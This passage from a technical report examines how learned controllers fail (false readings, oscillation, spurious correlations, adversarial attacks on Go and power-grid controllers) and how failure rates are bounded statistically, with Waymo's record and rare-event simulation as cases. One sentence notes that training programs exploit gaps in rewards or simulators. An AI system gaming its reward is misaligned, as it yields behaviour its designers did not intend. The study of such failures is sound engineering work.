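A false reading may cause a controller to do the wrong thing, and a controller that keeps learning may also learn from that reading. Ali and colleagues tested this with a network that forecasts temperatures in the hotel and updates itself every five minutes. The software rejects physically impossible readings and limits how much any single reading can change the network.

One study replayed 18 months of data and examined three brief spikes of 3.3 to 5.1 °C in the temperature readings. The next forecast was wrong by less than half a degree after two of the spikes, but by 6.5 °C after the third, which came during a noisy period. The forecasts settled within 45 minutes. The average error over the 18 months was between 0.16 and 0.45 °C, depending on the type of equipment, and three spikes among so many readings barely affect that average.

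A slow drift is more dangerous than a spike because each reading looks plausible. The miscalibrated thermometer in Luo's trial, for example, would pass any reasonable range check.

### Oscillation and instability

A controller can choose sensible actions one at a time and still make the plant unstable, because each action changes the measurements behind the next one. In a simple loop, a controller sees an error e and makes a correction that changes the plant by K × e in the opposite direction. The next error is

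e_next = (1 − K) × e

The error shrinks if K is between 0 and 2. If K is 2.2, each correction overshoots, so the error changes sign and grows by 20%. In the refrigeration plant, with a decision every five minutes, an error of 0.2 bar would grow to 1.8 bar within an hour.

In a conventional controller, an engineer chooses the gain K and can calculate which values keep the system stable. A neural network has no single K, because its output may change gradually with pressure in one region and abruptly in another.

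*Predictive reinforcement learning based adaptive PID controller* (2025) compares four learned methods of tuning a conventional feedback controller on a simulated process in which any deviation grows unless the controller corrects it. Three methods brought the process to its setpoint. With the fourth, the tuning began to oscillate and the output diverged.

Any performance measure would reveal a failure like that. Milder oscillation is easier to miss, since a room can stay at a comfortable temperature while its valve flips between open and closed. The hotel controller's commands jumped between extremes when it ran a type of room cooling unit it had not been trained on. *Enhancing Control Policy Smoothness by Aligning Actions with Predictions from Preceding States* (2026) describes rapid oscillation as a significant obstacle to using learned controllers on real hardware, because it wears out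 components. The paper's method penalizes oscillation during training.

### Accidental correlations

Historical data record what the old controller did, which makes cause and effect hard to separate. When a room gets hot, the controller opens the cooling valve, so open valves and hot rooms appear together in the data. A network can learn that pattern without learning that opening the valve cools the room.

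Ali and colleagues built a simulator that predicted a unit's behaviour by looking up similar moments in its history. For 26 of 45 units, simulated energy use fell when the valve opened and rose when it closed, which reversed the correct relationship in the raw data. A controller trained on this simulator could have learned to save energy by opening valves. The team corrected the simulator, but later abandoned it and trained directly on the recorded data.

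In Syracuse, Jiang and colleagues compared two models of the office. An ordinary neural network predicted temperature with an average error of 0.38 °C, slightly lower than the 0.41 °C of a network with physical laws built in. But when they changed the input from 4 kW of heating to 4 kW of cooling, the ordinary network predicted the same temperature, so it was useless for control despite its accuracy. More training data made this kind of error more frequent, perhaps because the added data covered more varied weather, which made the effect of the heating harder to pick out.

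Average error cannot reveal the problem when the test data come from the same controller as the training data, because the accidental pattern holds in both. Changing one input at a time, as Luo's team did, can reveal it. Building physical equations into the model also helps. Mulayim and colleagues found that the model in their Indiana house had learned a negative coefficient for solar heating, as if sunshine cooled the house, but the equations still prevented erratic control.

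### Inputs chosen by an adversary

Random testing mostly covers easy cases. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (2018), Uesato, Kumar and colleagues searched for starting conditions that would make a simulated humanoid fall or a simulated car crash under a learned controller. A well-trained controller fails too rarely to provide many examples, so they trained a second network on the failures of earlier, weaker versions to predict which conditions would cause failure. They then tested the final controller on the conditions this network rated most dangerous.

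For the humanoid, the search found a fall after a median of 33 attempts, compared with 110,000 for random testing. For the car, it took 5 attempts, compared with 1,000. The method depends on the final controller failing in ways related to how its predecessors failed. A later section explains how to estimate failure probability from such searches.

An opponent can also choose inputs throughout a task. In 2023, Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained a program to exploit KataGo, a superhuman program for the board game Go. The attacking program did not play Go well, but it won more than 97% of its games by drawing KataGo into blunders. Human experts could learn to provoke the same blunders. KataGo's excellent record against strong players had not revealed this weakness. In 2024, Tom Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, and newly trained attackers beat all of them.

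Similar attacks work on simulated power grids. Chung and Zhang (2026), in *Utilizing Adversarial Training for Robust Voltage Control*, trained a controller for a standard test network with 123 connection points. They assumed an attacker who knows the controller's parameters and can falsify its voltage readings by up to a tenth of the nominal voltage. One attack calculates the most harmful direction in which to change each reading and changes it in a single step. The other takes 20 smaller steps and recalculates the direction each time. For each simulated hour, they counted one violation for every connection point more than 5% from nominal voltage, and each test covered 1,200 hours.

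| Voltage readings | Average reward per day | Voltage violations |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | −7.11 | 650 |
| One-step attack | −23.34 | 3,000 |
| Repeated-step attack | −19.96 | 5,437 |

The one-step attack reduces average reward more, but the other attack is much worse when measured by voltage violations. The rankings differ because the reward also counts power losses and the cost of switching equipment. An engineer who ranked threats by average reward would defend against the wrong attack first.

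Chung and Zhang then trained controllers against each attack. The one trained against the repeated-step attack had no violations under either attack, and it also outperformed the original controller when the readings were correct. The one trained against the one-step attack still had 257 violations under the stronger, repeated-step attack. These results are encouraging, but the tests used the same two attack methods and limits as the training. The Go experiments suggest that a new kind of attack could still succeed.

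### Comparison with conventional controllers

Conventional controllers share many of these weaknesses. They act on false readings, oscillate when badly tuned, and do the wrong thing if an engineer specifies the wrong goal. They also perform worse when a plant differs from its model. On the EXL-50U fusion machine, both the learned controller and a conventional one derived from a mathematical model needed an extra term to correct persistent errors caused by such differences.

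The main difference between the failures of conventional and learned controllers is how well an engineer can predict them. If the pressure sensor in a refrigeration plant reads 1 bar low, a conventional pressure controller will hold the true pressure 1 bar too high. An engineer can predict this and set the safety margin to allow for it. A learned controller that uses 50 measurements may respond to the same fault in different ways, depending on the other 49 and on patterns in its training data.

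A training program is also much more likely than a person writing a rule for a heat pump to exploit a gap in the reward or an error in the simulator, because it tries millions of variations to see which scores best.

The effects of a repair are also harder to contain in a learned controller. An engineer who corrects a rule can usually trace which other functions use it, but retraining can change a network's behaviour anywhere. In Syracuse, the update that trained the controller on the heat lamps left it unable to handle a warm day.

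## What failure-free operation can prove

An engineer can find out how often a controller fails in service by running it under ordinary conditions and counting the dangerous failures. For a good controller, the count is usually zero. Zero failures in a month is much weaker evidence than zero in a thousand years, and an engineer can calculate the difference with a simple formula.

### The rule of three

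Suppose that dangerous failures occur at random, at a constant average rate of λ per hour. The probability of seeing none in T hours is

P(no failures) = e^(−λT)

When λT = 3, this probability is about 5%. A system with a failure rate above 3/T would therefore fail at least once in more than 95% of tests of this length. An engineer who has seen no failures can reject such rates and state, with 95% confidence, that

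λ ≤ 3/T

The 95% means that a system whose true failure rate is above the limit has at most one chance in 20 of passing the test by luck. The 95% is not the probability that this particular system is safe, which also depends on what the engineer knew before the test. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6. If one failure occurs during the test, the 3 becomes 4.7 at 95% confidence.

The illustrative refrigeration plant has a target of 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour, so the engineer needs 3 × 10⁷ failure-free hours to support a claim that the plant meets it. That is about 3,400 years of operation for one plant, or 3.4 years for a thousand identical ones.

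| Failure-free record | Hours | Highest rate it leaves open (per hour) | One failure in |
|---|---|---|---|
| One plant, 35 days | 840 | 3.6 × 10⁻³ | 12 days |
| One plant, 1 year | 8,760 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁴ | 4 months |
| One plant, 10 years | 87,600 | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.3 years |
| 1,000 plants, 1 year | 8.8 million | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 330 years |
| 1,000 plants, 3.4 years | 30 million | 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

The first row matches the 35-day run at Yokkaichi. A controller that failed dangerously every 12 days on average would complete such a run without a dangerous failure about one time in 20. A later section covers how an independent shutdown reduces the testing needed.

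The rule also assumes that each condition occurs as often in the test as in normal service, and that somebody notices every failure. A refrigeration trial held only in spring and autumn would break the first assumption. *A Formalism for Conservative Claims about Dependability* separates doubt about such assumptions from doubt about whether the test was long enough. Suppose an engineer is 90% sure of the assumptions, and the test would justify 95% confidence if they were true. The engineer can then guarantee only 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, and more testing cannot raise this figure above 90%.

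IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing of software most strongly at SIL 4, where it is hardest. Daniels and Tudor note that the standard recognises how difficult it is to demonstrate very high reliability this way. At the upper limit of the SIL 4 band, 10⁻⁸ per hour, the rule of three requires about 34,000 years of failure-free operation.

### Repair and redundancy

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system that is allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Such a system runs for about 10¹⁰ hours between failures. They calculated how long testers would wait, on average, to see one failure.

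| Copies on test | Expected time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Systems of this kind are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

One possible alternative is a reliability-growth model. Testers run a program until it fails, repair the fault and run it again. They then fit a curve to the falling failure rate and extend it to predict the rate after further repairs. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. In one program, the probability of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.00077 after the sixth. The target was 2.78 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input for a system that handles ten inputs a second.

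According to the fitted curve, the program would reach the target after 23 repairs. But a fault must cause a failure before anyone can repair it, and the 23rd would take about 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs, the wait for the last fault ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years.

These figures assume that the curve stays accurate far beyond the data, which is doubtful. The curve predicts that each repair cuts the failure rate by a factor of four, but the last three repairs in the data cut it by only about a third each. After the sixth repair, the predicted rate is about three times too low. Retraining a neural network is even less likely to follow a smooth curve, because it can introduce new faults while removing old ones.

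Another idea is to have separate teams write three versions of a program and use the majority's output. Suppose each version fails on one input in a million and the system handles one input a second. If the versions fail independently, the majority is wrong about 10⁻⁸ times an hour. If their failures are not independent, the hourly failure probability could be anywhere from zero to about 1%. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, in which 27 versions of a program each processed a million test cases. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

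Ordinary testing also cannot establish that versions fail independently. If each version fails once in 10⁵ hours, independence implies a joint failure about once in 10¹⁰ hours. But the true rate could be once in 10⁷ hours, and a century of testing would still probably reveal no joint failure. Neural networks trained on the same records share any gaps in those records, which is an obvious reason for them to fail together.

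### Slow systems that run quickly in simulation

Butler and Finelli allow one exception. A test needs a certain number of inputs, and a slow system receives few inputs in each hour of real operation. If a computer can process them much faster than they arrive in service, the test becomes shorter. The expected test time is

D = R × K × t / P

where R is the time needed to test one input, K is the number of inputs per hour of real operation, t is the length of the mission in hours, and P is the permitted probability of failure during the mission. With R at 0.1 seconds and the same one-in-a-billion target, the test takes 1.14 million years at ten inputs a second, but 32 years at one input an hour and 16 months at one a day.

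The refrigeration controller makes only 12 decisions an hour, so the 3 × 10⁷ hours that the rule of three requires contain 3.6 × 10⁸ decisions. A single computer taking 0.1 seconds per decision would need about 14 months to test them, and 100 such computers would need about four days. Checking the results is also easy, because the simulator only has to record whether the pressure reached 16 bar. In other systems, working out the correct answer can take longer than running the program.

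However, this calculation treats each decision as a separate trial. The pressure at 3 pm depends on what the controller did at 2 pm, so engineers have to simulate continuous operation or start each trial from a realistic state. They also need to vary the conditions enough. If they replayed one recorded year of weather and equipment faults 3,400 times, a deterministic controller would do the same thing each time, and they would still have only one year of evidence.

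The simulated conditions must also match reality. If condenser fans fail ten times as often in the plant as in the simulator, the test will understate the danger from fan failures by about a factor of ten. If the simulator leaves out a kind of fault, no number of runs will reveal its effects. Four days of computing can therefore replace 3,400 years of operation only to the extent that engineers trust the simulator.

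Software engineers disagree about how often such measurements are worth attempting. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that quantification is possible in at least one meaningful case but unlikely to be practical in every case. Standards are therefore unlikely to require it, and a developer who only follows a standard may miss a chance to reduce risk. The refrigeration controller is a good candidate for quantification because it is slow and its dangerous failure is easy to recognise.

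### Adding prior belief

The rule of three uses only the test record. Engineers normally know more, for example how the system was designed and whether earlier versions worked. Bayesian statistics can include this knowledge. Engineers express their uncertainty by assigning a probability to each possible failure rate, then update these probabilities as the system runs.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini applied this approach to very reliable software in a paper published in 1993. They had submitted it in 1990, as Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*. One of their results concerns an observer who starts with no preference among failure rates. After T failure-free hours, this observer's probability that the system will survive another t hours is

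T / (T + t)

A plant that has run for a year without a dangerous failure has an even chance of running a second year without one. To be 99% sure that it will have none in the next 20 years, an observer would need to have seen 1,980 failure-free years. Prior knowledge can shorten the test, but only if the engineer already has strong reasons to trust the system.

Engineers find it hard to state prior probabilities they actually believe for every possible failure rate, and a careless choice can make the conclusion too optimistic. Conservative Bayesian inference, developed largely by Littlewood, Strigini and their colleagues in London, requires them to state only one or two beliefs. The conclusion is then calculated from whichever prior fits those beliefs and gives the most pessimistic result.

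In a simple version, the engineer has confidence θ, before any operation, that the failure rate is no higher than a very low value ε. The aim is to claim a less strict limit p. The worst case consistent with this belief is a rate of exactly ε with probability θ, and a rate just above p with probability 1 − θ. A bad system just above the limit is the hardest kind to catch, and a good system at ε is the least likely of the good ones to pass. After T failure-free hours, Bayes' rule guarantees that

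confidence in λ ≤ p is at least θe^(−εT) / [θe^(−εT) + (1 − θ)e^(−pT)]

For the refrigeration plant, let p be the target of 10⁻⁷ per hour and ε be one tenth of p. The table gives the failure-free operation needed for 95% confidence.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁸ | Failure-free hours | Years for one plant |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.7 × 10⁷ | 6,500 |
| 50% | 3.3 × 10⁷ | 3,700 |
| 90% | 8.3 × 10⁶ | 950 |
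| 95% | 0 | 0 |

The 95% in this calculation is a degree of belief, so it differs in meaning from the 95% in the rule of three, but the two testing requirements are still useful to compare. Prior confidence of 50% saves no testing relative to the rule of three, while prior confidence of 90% cuts it by almost three quarters. Starting from 90%, a year of operation at a thousand plants would raise the engineer's confidence to about 95%, while a 35-day trial at one plant would raise it to 90.0007%.

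Most of the assurance must therefore come from evidence other than the operating record. Learned components lack the full specification and readable code that could provide such evidence, so 90% prior confidence is harder to justify. A researcher who helped apply the method to driverless cars wrote in a 2025 mailing-list message, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, that "strong claims remain hard to prove" and depend heavily on the confidence held before operation.

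### Retraining and shared defects

All these calculations use the operating hours of one fixed system. A retrained network is a different system, so its count starts again at zero. With daily retraining, as in Luo's trial, the count never passes 24 hours, and 24 hours without a failure rule out only rates above one failure every eight hours.

Failure-free hours from the old version do not automatically count as evidence for a new version that seems better, because retraining can make a network worse in situations that nobody tested, as it did in Syracuse. Even if the new version is guaranteed to be better, the old hours do not always justify the same confidence in it. Suppose an engineer believes that a controller is equally likely to be excellent, with 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, or poor, with 10⁻³. After 10,000 failure-free hours, the engineer can be more than 99.99% sure that it is excellent,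 because a poor one would almost certainly have failed.

Now suppose the developers improve the poor version to 10⁻⁵ failures per hour and leave the excellent one unchanged. The new controller cannot be worse than the old one. But a system with that failure rate will usually survive a 10,000-hour test, so passing the test now justifies only about 52% confidence that the controller is excellent. An engineer who reused beliefs about the old controller because the new one "can only be better" would be badly overconfident. In *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao derive cautious limits for claims of improvement.

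A large fleet collects hours quickly, but identical copies share their defects. If a thousand copies of the program that mishandles 29 February had started on 1 March 2016, they would have completed 30 million failure-free hours by August 2019. By the rule of three, that is enough to support the refrigeration plant's target, yet every copy would have failed on 29 February 2020.

Unusual weather can have a similar effect. A thousand refrigeration plants in one region go through the same heatwaves, so their records contain much less independent evidence than a thousand separate histories would. Shared weather also concentrates the harm. A thousand failures spread over many years are a maintenance problem, but on one afternoon they could overwhelm the emergency services.

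### The record of driverless cars

Driverless cars now have a very large public operating record. A decade ago, two researchers at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, calculated how much driving would be enough. Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*, used the formula

n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R)

where n is the number of failure-free miles, C is the required confidence, and R is the probability of driving one mile without a failure. For rare failures, this is the rule of three again, with miles in place of hours. They compared driverless cars with American drivers in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles.

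| What the miles must show, with 95% confidence | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than the human rate, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate 20% below the human rate | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row also requires an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. The calculation treats the human rate as fixed and exactly known, although it had fallen since 1994, when it was 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not prove safety by test driving alone before releasing the cars.

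Waymo, a driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet, has since put the cars into service and collected much of this evidence while carrying paying passengers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with no human driver. Waymo's analysis found 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance, about 183 instead of 1,024. For crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, the reduction was 95%, about 3 instead of 58.

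The reduction in injuries is convincing. Waymo compared its cars with people driving passenger vehicles in the same areas and gave more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also counted crashes that were other drivers' fault. The comparison does not adjust for time of day and relies on an estimate of how many human crashes go unreported, but neither seems likely to explain a fivefold difference. Waymo publishes its data so that others can repeat the analysis. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an independent research group funded by insurers, also found fewer crashes in an earlier study of about 50 million driverless miles (*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*).

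The reduction varied by type of crash. Injury crashes at intersections fell by 96%, but rear-end injury crashes fell by only 48%. The data also combine many software releases. Waymo explains that dividing the miles among releases would leave too few for reliable comparisons, and that recent releases account for most of the driving. The analysis is therefore good evidence about the service as a whole but weaker evidence about the current release.

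Waymo does not publish a separate comparison of deaths because it has too few miles for a statistically significant result. Even if nobody had died in any crash, the rule of three would give an upper limit of

3 / 271.3 million miles ≈ 1.1 deaths per 100 million miles

This is almost exactly the human rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A record with no deaths would therefore barely show that the cars were no more deadly than human drivers, and one death would raise the limit to about 1.7. The comparison is also rough, because the human figure covers every kind of road in the country, while Waymo's analysis covers city streets.

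The fall in serious injuries makes a lower death rate likely, since many of the kinds of crash that cause serious injuries also cause deaths. Waymo also points to simulations of past fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But human drivers had caused these crashes, so simulating them cannot reveal a new kind of crash that only a computer would cause.

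At an average of 25 miles per hour, Waymo's 271.3 million miles amount to about 11 million hours. If none of them had involved a death, that record would support an upper limit of about 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour. Even a record this large would fall short of the refrigeration plant's requirement by almost a factor of three.

### The freeway restriction

In November 2026, California restricted Waymo's cars for behaviour that no one could have predicted from the injury statistics. Three of the cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, and another appeared to try to get around patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred the company from freeways starting 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety" (KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo said the Highway 101 incident caused no injuries or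 collisions (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*).

The published comparison left out freeways because Waymo had driven too few miles on them. But it would not have counted these incidents on city streets either, since a car that drives past construction workers without hitting anyone is recorded as driving safely. Near misses like this are more common than deaths, so regulators can act on them long before a difference in the death rate can be measured.

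After its cars drove into construction zones on 18 May, Waymo accepted restrictions and took corrective action, and in June it recalled nearly 4,000 cars to stop them from doing so again. The November incidents came after those measures. The failure-free miles between May and November had provided little evidence about whether the repair worked, because most freeway miles contain no construction closure.

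The three failures at Burlingame were also not independent, because the cars all ran Waymo's software and met the same closure. Whatever misled the first car could easily mislead the next two. Waymo responded by suspending freeway rides in every city that had them, although the order applied only in California. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists five such areas, including Phoenix, Miami and Austin. The suspension was the company's second halt to freeway rides in 2026 (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

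The DMV will keep the restriction in place until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Because the order covers testing as well as passenger service, the company cannot gather that evidence on California's freeways. It will have to do so elsewhere, such as on closed tracks and in simulators, where it can stage thousands of construction closures without endangering anyone.

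## Estimating rare failures in simulation

A simulator can stage dangerous situations far more often than they occur in service. Engineers use this for falsification, which is a search for any conditions under which the system fails, so that developers can see what to repair. They also use it to estimate how often the system would fail, the quantity that a safety target limits. Finding ten collisions does not show how probable they are, because all ten may depend on conditions that almost never occur. *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) describes a related task, the search for the most probable failure.

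To estimate the probability of failure, engineers need a model that assigns probabilities to disturbances such as weather, sensor noise and equipment faults. Most methods also need a measure of how close a run came to failure. For the illustrative refrigeration plant, this could be the peak pressure, since a run that reaches 15.5 bar comes closer to the 16-bar limit than one that reaches 13 bar. For vehicles, it is usually the smallest distance to another road user.

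### Searching for failures

Adaptive stress testing (AST) uses reinforcement learning to train an opponent for the system. At each step of a simulation, the opponent chooses a disturbance a and receives a reward of log p(a), where p(a) is the probability of a under the disturbance model. If the run ends without a failure, the opponent receives a penalty that is larger the further the system stayed from failure. The log-probabilities add up to the logarithm of the probability of the whole sequence, so the total reward is highest for the most probable sequence of disturbances that causes a failure. In the refrigeration plant, one failed fan on a hot day would give a higher reward than four simultaneous fan failures, if both pushed the pressure to 16 bar.

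*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applies AST to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. The planner uses rules and conventional optimisation. In the simulated scenario, another vehicle cuts in front of the truck while noise distorts the truck's estimate of that vehicle's position.

They also tested diffusion-based failure sampling (DiFS), which starts with 500 random noise sequences and keeps the 30% that bring the vehicles closest together. It then trains a diffusion model, the kind of neural network behind many image generators, to produce similar sequences, and repeats the selection. AST and DiFS each had 1,000 training runs before the final test.

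| Method | Test runs | Runs ending in a collision | Computing cost per collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 2,000 | 0% | None found |
| AST | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| DiFS | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

Both searches found failures that plain sampling had missed. The 94.6% is the opponent's success rate, not an estimate of how often the truck would crash. AST tended to repeat one pattern of noise, while DiFS found more varied and much more probable failures. In four of the nine DiFS collisions, the truck could not have braked hard enough to avoid the crash. Warner and colleagues attribute the other five to the planner.

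They did not estimate a failure probability. The 2,000 plain runs without a collision show only, by the rule of three, that it is below about 0.15% per cut-in for this scenario and noise.

In *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026) tried to reduce the number of computationally intensive simulations. They trained a diffusion model on pairs of inputs and system responses, and a second network to predict how close each pair is to failure. The second network steers the diffusion model towards cases close to failure, and only the chosen candidates are run in the full simulator. A wrong prediction therefore wastes a simulation but cannot produce a false report of failure.

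Khandait and colleagues compared DIFFTILT with an existing search method, FReaK, over ten attempts at each task. In one task, five simulated cars had to stay more than 7.5 units apart. Both methods found a violation every time, but DIFFTILT needed an average of 10 to 18 simulations and FReaK about 110. DIFFTILT did worse on an automatic gearbox. For three of the ten requirements, it never found a violation, while FReaK always did. Two of these three concerned gear changes. Because gears change in jumps, many different inputs received the same score, so the scores could not guide the search. They did not report how plain sampling would have done, and they did not estimate the probability of the failures.

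### Importance sampling

The direct way to estimate a failure probability p is to draw disturbances at their natural frequencies, run the simulator N times and count the failures. Zuev (2015), in *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation*, shows that for small p the relative error is about

1 / √(N × p)

Suppose each run covers ten hours of the refrigeration plant's operation, so that the target of 10⁻⁷ failures per hour becomes a probability of about 10⁻⁶ per run. If the plant fails at exactly the target rate, an estimate with a 10% relative error needs 10⁸ runs. With 120 decisions per run and 0.1 seconds per decision, one computer would take 38 years to complete them.

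Importance sampling makes failures common, then corrects for having done so. The engineer draws disturbances x from a new distribution q(x) in place of the natural one, f(x), and gives each run a weight

w(x) = f(x) / q(x)

The estimate is the total weight of the failing runs divided by N, the total number of runs. A failing run whose disturbances are 50 times as common in the simulation as in reality counts as one-fiftieth of a failure.

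Suppose a tenth of the runs now fail, all with nearly equal weights. Each weight must be about 10⁻⁵ for the estimated failure probability to be 10⁻⁶. The remaining uncertainty is in the fraction of runs that fail, which has a relative error of √(0.9 / 0.1N), or 3/√N. The error falls to 10% at 900 runs, which take the same computer three hours.

The reduction in runs depends on knowing where the failures are. Suppose half the failure probability comes from hot afternoons with a stopped fan, and half from a pressure sensor that reads low. The engineer thinks only of the fans, and so chooses a q that makes fan failures common and sensor faults almost absent. A tenth of the runs still fail, but each failure has a weight of about 5 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate is 5 × 10⁻⁷, half the true value. The calculated error is still 10%, because it reflects only the failures that occurred in the simulation.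 More runs would reduce the calculated error, but the estimate would still be wrong.

Although importance sampling is correct on average, almost every individual study can still underestimate the failure probability. If q gave the sensor failures a probability of 10⁻⁹, one such run would have a weight of 500 and raise the estimate from 5 × 10⁻⁷ to more than 0.5. Fewer than one in a million 900-run studies would contain such a run, and the rest would report half the true probability. *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021) warns that standard diagnostic checks can miss this kind of error.

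One method calculates an upper limit on the failure probability, using a neural network to mark out a region that contains all the failures. The method can guarantee that the region contains them all if making any condition worse never turns a failure into a success. This assumption is plausible for a conventional pressure controller as the weather gets hotter, but a learned controller might handle 38 °C well and 35 °C badly, which would violate it.

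### Learning where to sample

The cross-entropy method finds a suitable q automatically:

1. Run a batch of simulations with disturbances from the current distribution.
2. Select the runs that came closest to failure, typically 1% to 10% of the batch.
3. Fit a new distribution to those runs, using weights to correct for the current one.
4. Repeat until enough of the runs fail, then use the final distribution for importance sampling.

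*The Cross-Entropy Method for Estimation* (Kroese, Rubinstein and Glynn, 2013) applies the method to a project of ten tasks with random durations, each averaging one unit of time, to estimate the probability that the project takes at least 20 units. The slowest tenth of each batch took at least 7.05 units in the first round, then 11.09, 14.69, 17.87 and finally 20. The final million runs gave a probability of 1.72 × 10⁻⁶ with an estimated error of 2%, while a million runs of plain sampling gave 3 × 10⁻⁶ with an estimated error of 60%. Plain sampling would need about 1.5 billion runs to match the 2% error, compared with 1.5 million for the whole cross-entropy procedure.

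The method becomes less reliable as the number of random quantities grows. In another example, with 80 random quantities, the true probability was about 8.1 × 10⁻²⁸. A typical estimate was 3 × 10⁻²⁸, less than half the true value, even though its stated error was 30%.

Long simulations have this problem because the weights of successive steps multiply. A refrigeration controller makes 288 decisions a day. If a new distribution changed the probability of the disturbances by only 5% at each step, always in the same direction, the weight after a day would be off by a factor of more than a million. In *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024) let the distribution depend on the system's current state. In the refrigeration plant, this method could make fan failures more likely only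 when the pressure was already high. Their estimates for four simulated systems were more accurate than those from plain sampling and earlier forms of importance sampling.

Searches that learn from a controller's weaker predecessors, like the one by Uesato and colleagues, can also supply a sampling distribution. If a network predicts a failure probability h(x) for each starting condition, the best sampling distribution is proportional to f(x) × √h(x). The square root gives some protection against an overconfident network. A condition with a predicted failure probability of 1 in 10,000 still gets a hundredth of the weight of one predicted to fail every time, but a condition that the network wrongly rates at zero is never sampled.

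### Subset simulation

Siu-Kui Au and James Beck developed subset simulation for buildings and bridges at risk from earthquakes. It writes a small probability as a product of larger ones. For example, the probability of reaching 16 bar is

P(reaching 14) × P(reaching 15, given 14) × P(reaching 16, given 15)

In practice, the program chooses the levels as it goes. It might start with 1,000 ordinary runs and find that a tenth of them exceeded 13.5 bar. It keeps those 100 runs and creates 900 more by making small random changes to their disturbances. If a changed run stays below 13.5 bar, the program rejects it and counts the original again. It also rejects some changes that make the disturbances less probable, so that the new runs occur in their natural proportions. It then finds the pressure that a tenth of these 1,000 runs exceeded, and repeats the process. Six levels with a probability of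 one tenth each give an overall probability of 10⁻⁶.

Subset simulation needs about 100,000 runs to estimate a failure probability of 10⁻⁵ with a 10% error, and plain sampling needs 10 million, according to calculations in *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026).

The method relies on near-failures leading to failures. A hot afternoon raises the pressure gradually, but a valve that jams shut might take it from 13 to 16 bar at once. The early levels would then discard the runs most like the real failures. *Niching Subset Simulation* (2022) gives a mathematical example in which the method moves away from the most probable failures and severely underestimates the total failure probability. Over 100 repetitions, the estimates fell into two groups. Repetition can therefore expose the problem, but only if some repetitions find the missing failures.

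Wang and colleagues replace the hand-chosen measure of closeness with one learned from examples. In a test on images of handwritten digits, the method's average error was 400 to 500 times smaller than that of ordinary subset simulation. However, the method needs labelled examples of failure, which are scarce when the controller is good.

### A limit that allows for missed failures

Dietrich, Krasowski and colleagues (2026), in *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets*, derive an upper limit that remains valid if the search has missed some failures. They wanted to check sets of starting states that a simplified model had classed as safe. They draw a fraction α of the runs from the region that looks dangerous and the rest from the natural distribution, so no weight can exceed W = 1/(1 − α). With confidence 1 − β, the failure probability is then at most

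m + √(2V ln(2/β) / N) + 7W ln(2/β) / (3(N − 1))

where m and V are the mean and variance of the weighted results, with each successful run counted as zero.

In one test, Dietrich and colleagues simulated a quadcopter that had to stay within a range of heights. They estimated the true failure probability at about 0.0137 from 10⁸ plain runs. Their method gave an upper limit of 0.0138 with a million runs and 99.9999% confidence, compared with 0.0143 for a standard limit based on plain sampling. Their limit was still valid even though the region they had marked as dangerous missed some of the failures.

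This is a defensible probability for the simulated drone, and neither the truck study nor DIFFTILT produced one. But the drone failed about once in 73 starts, so plain sampling could find its failures easily. The method offers less for rare failures, because the last term of the formula is at least 8.6/N at 95% confidence, even if no run fails. An upper limit of 10⁻⁶ takes at least 8.6 million runs, while plain sampling needs 3 million runs without a failure, by the rule of three. The 900-run estimate needs so few runs only because it assumes that the engineer has overlooked nothing.

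### The assumed probabilities

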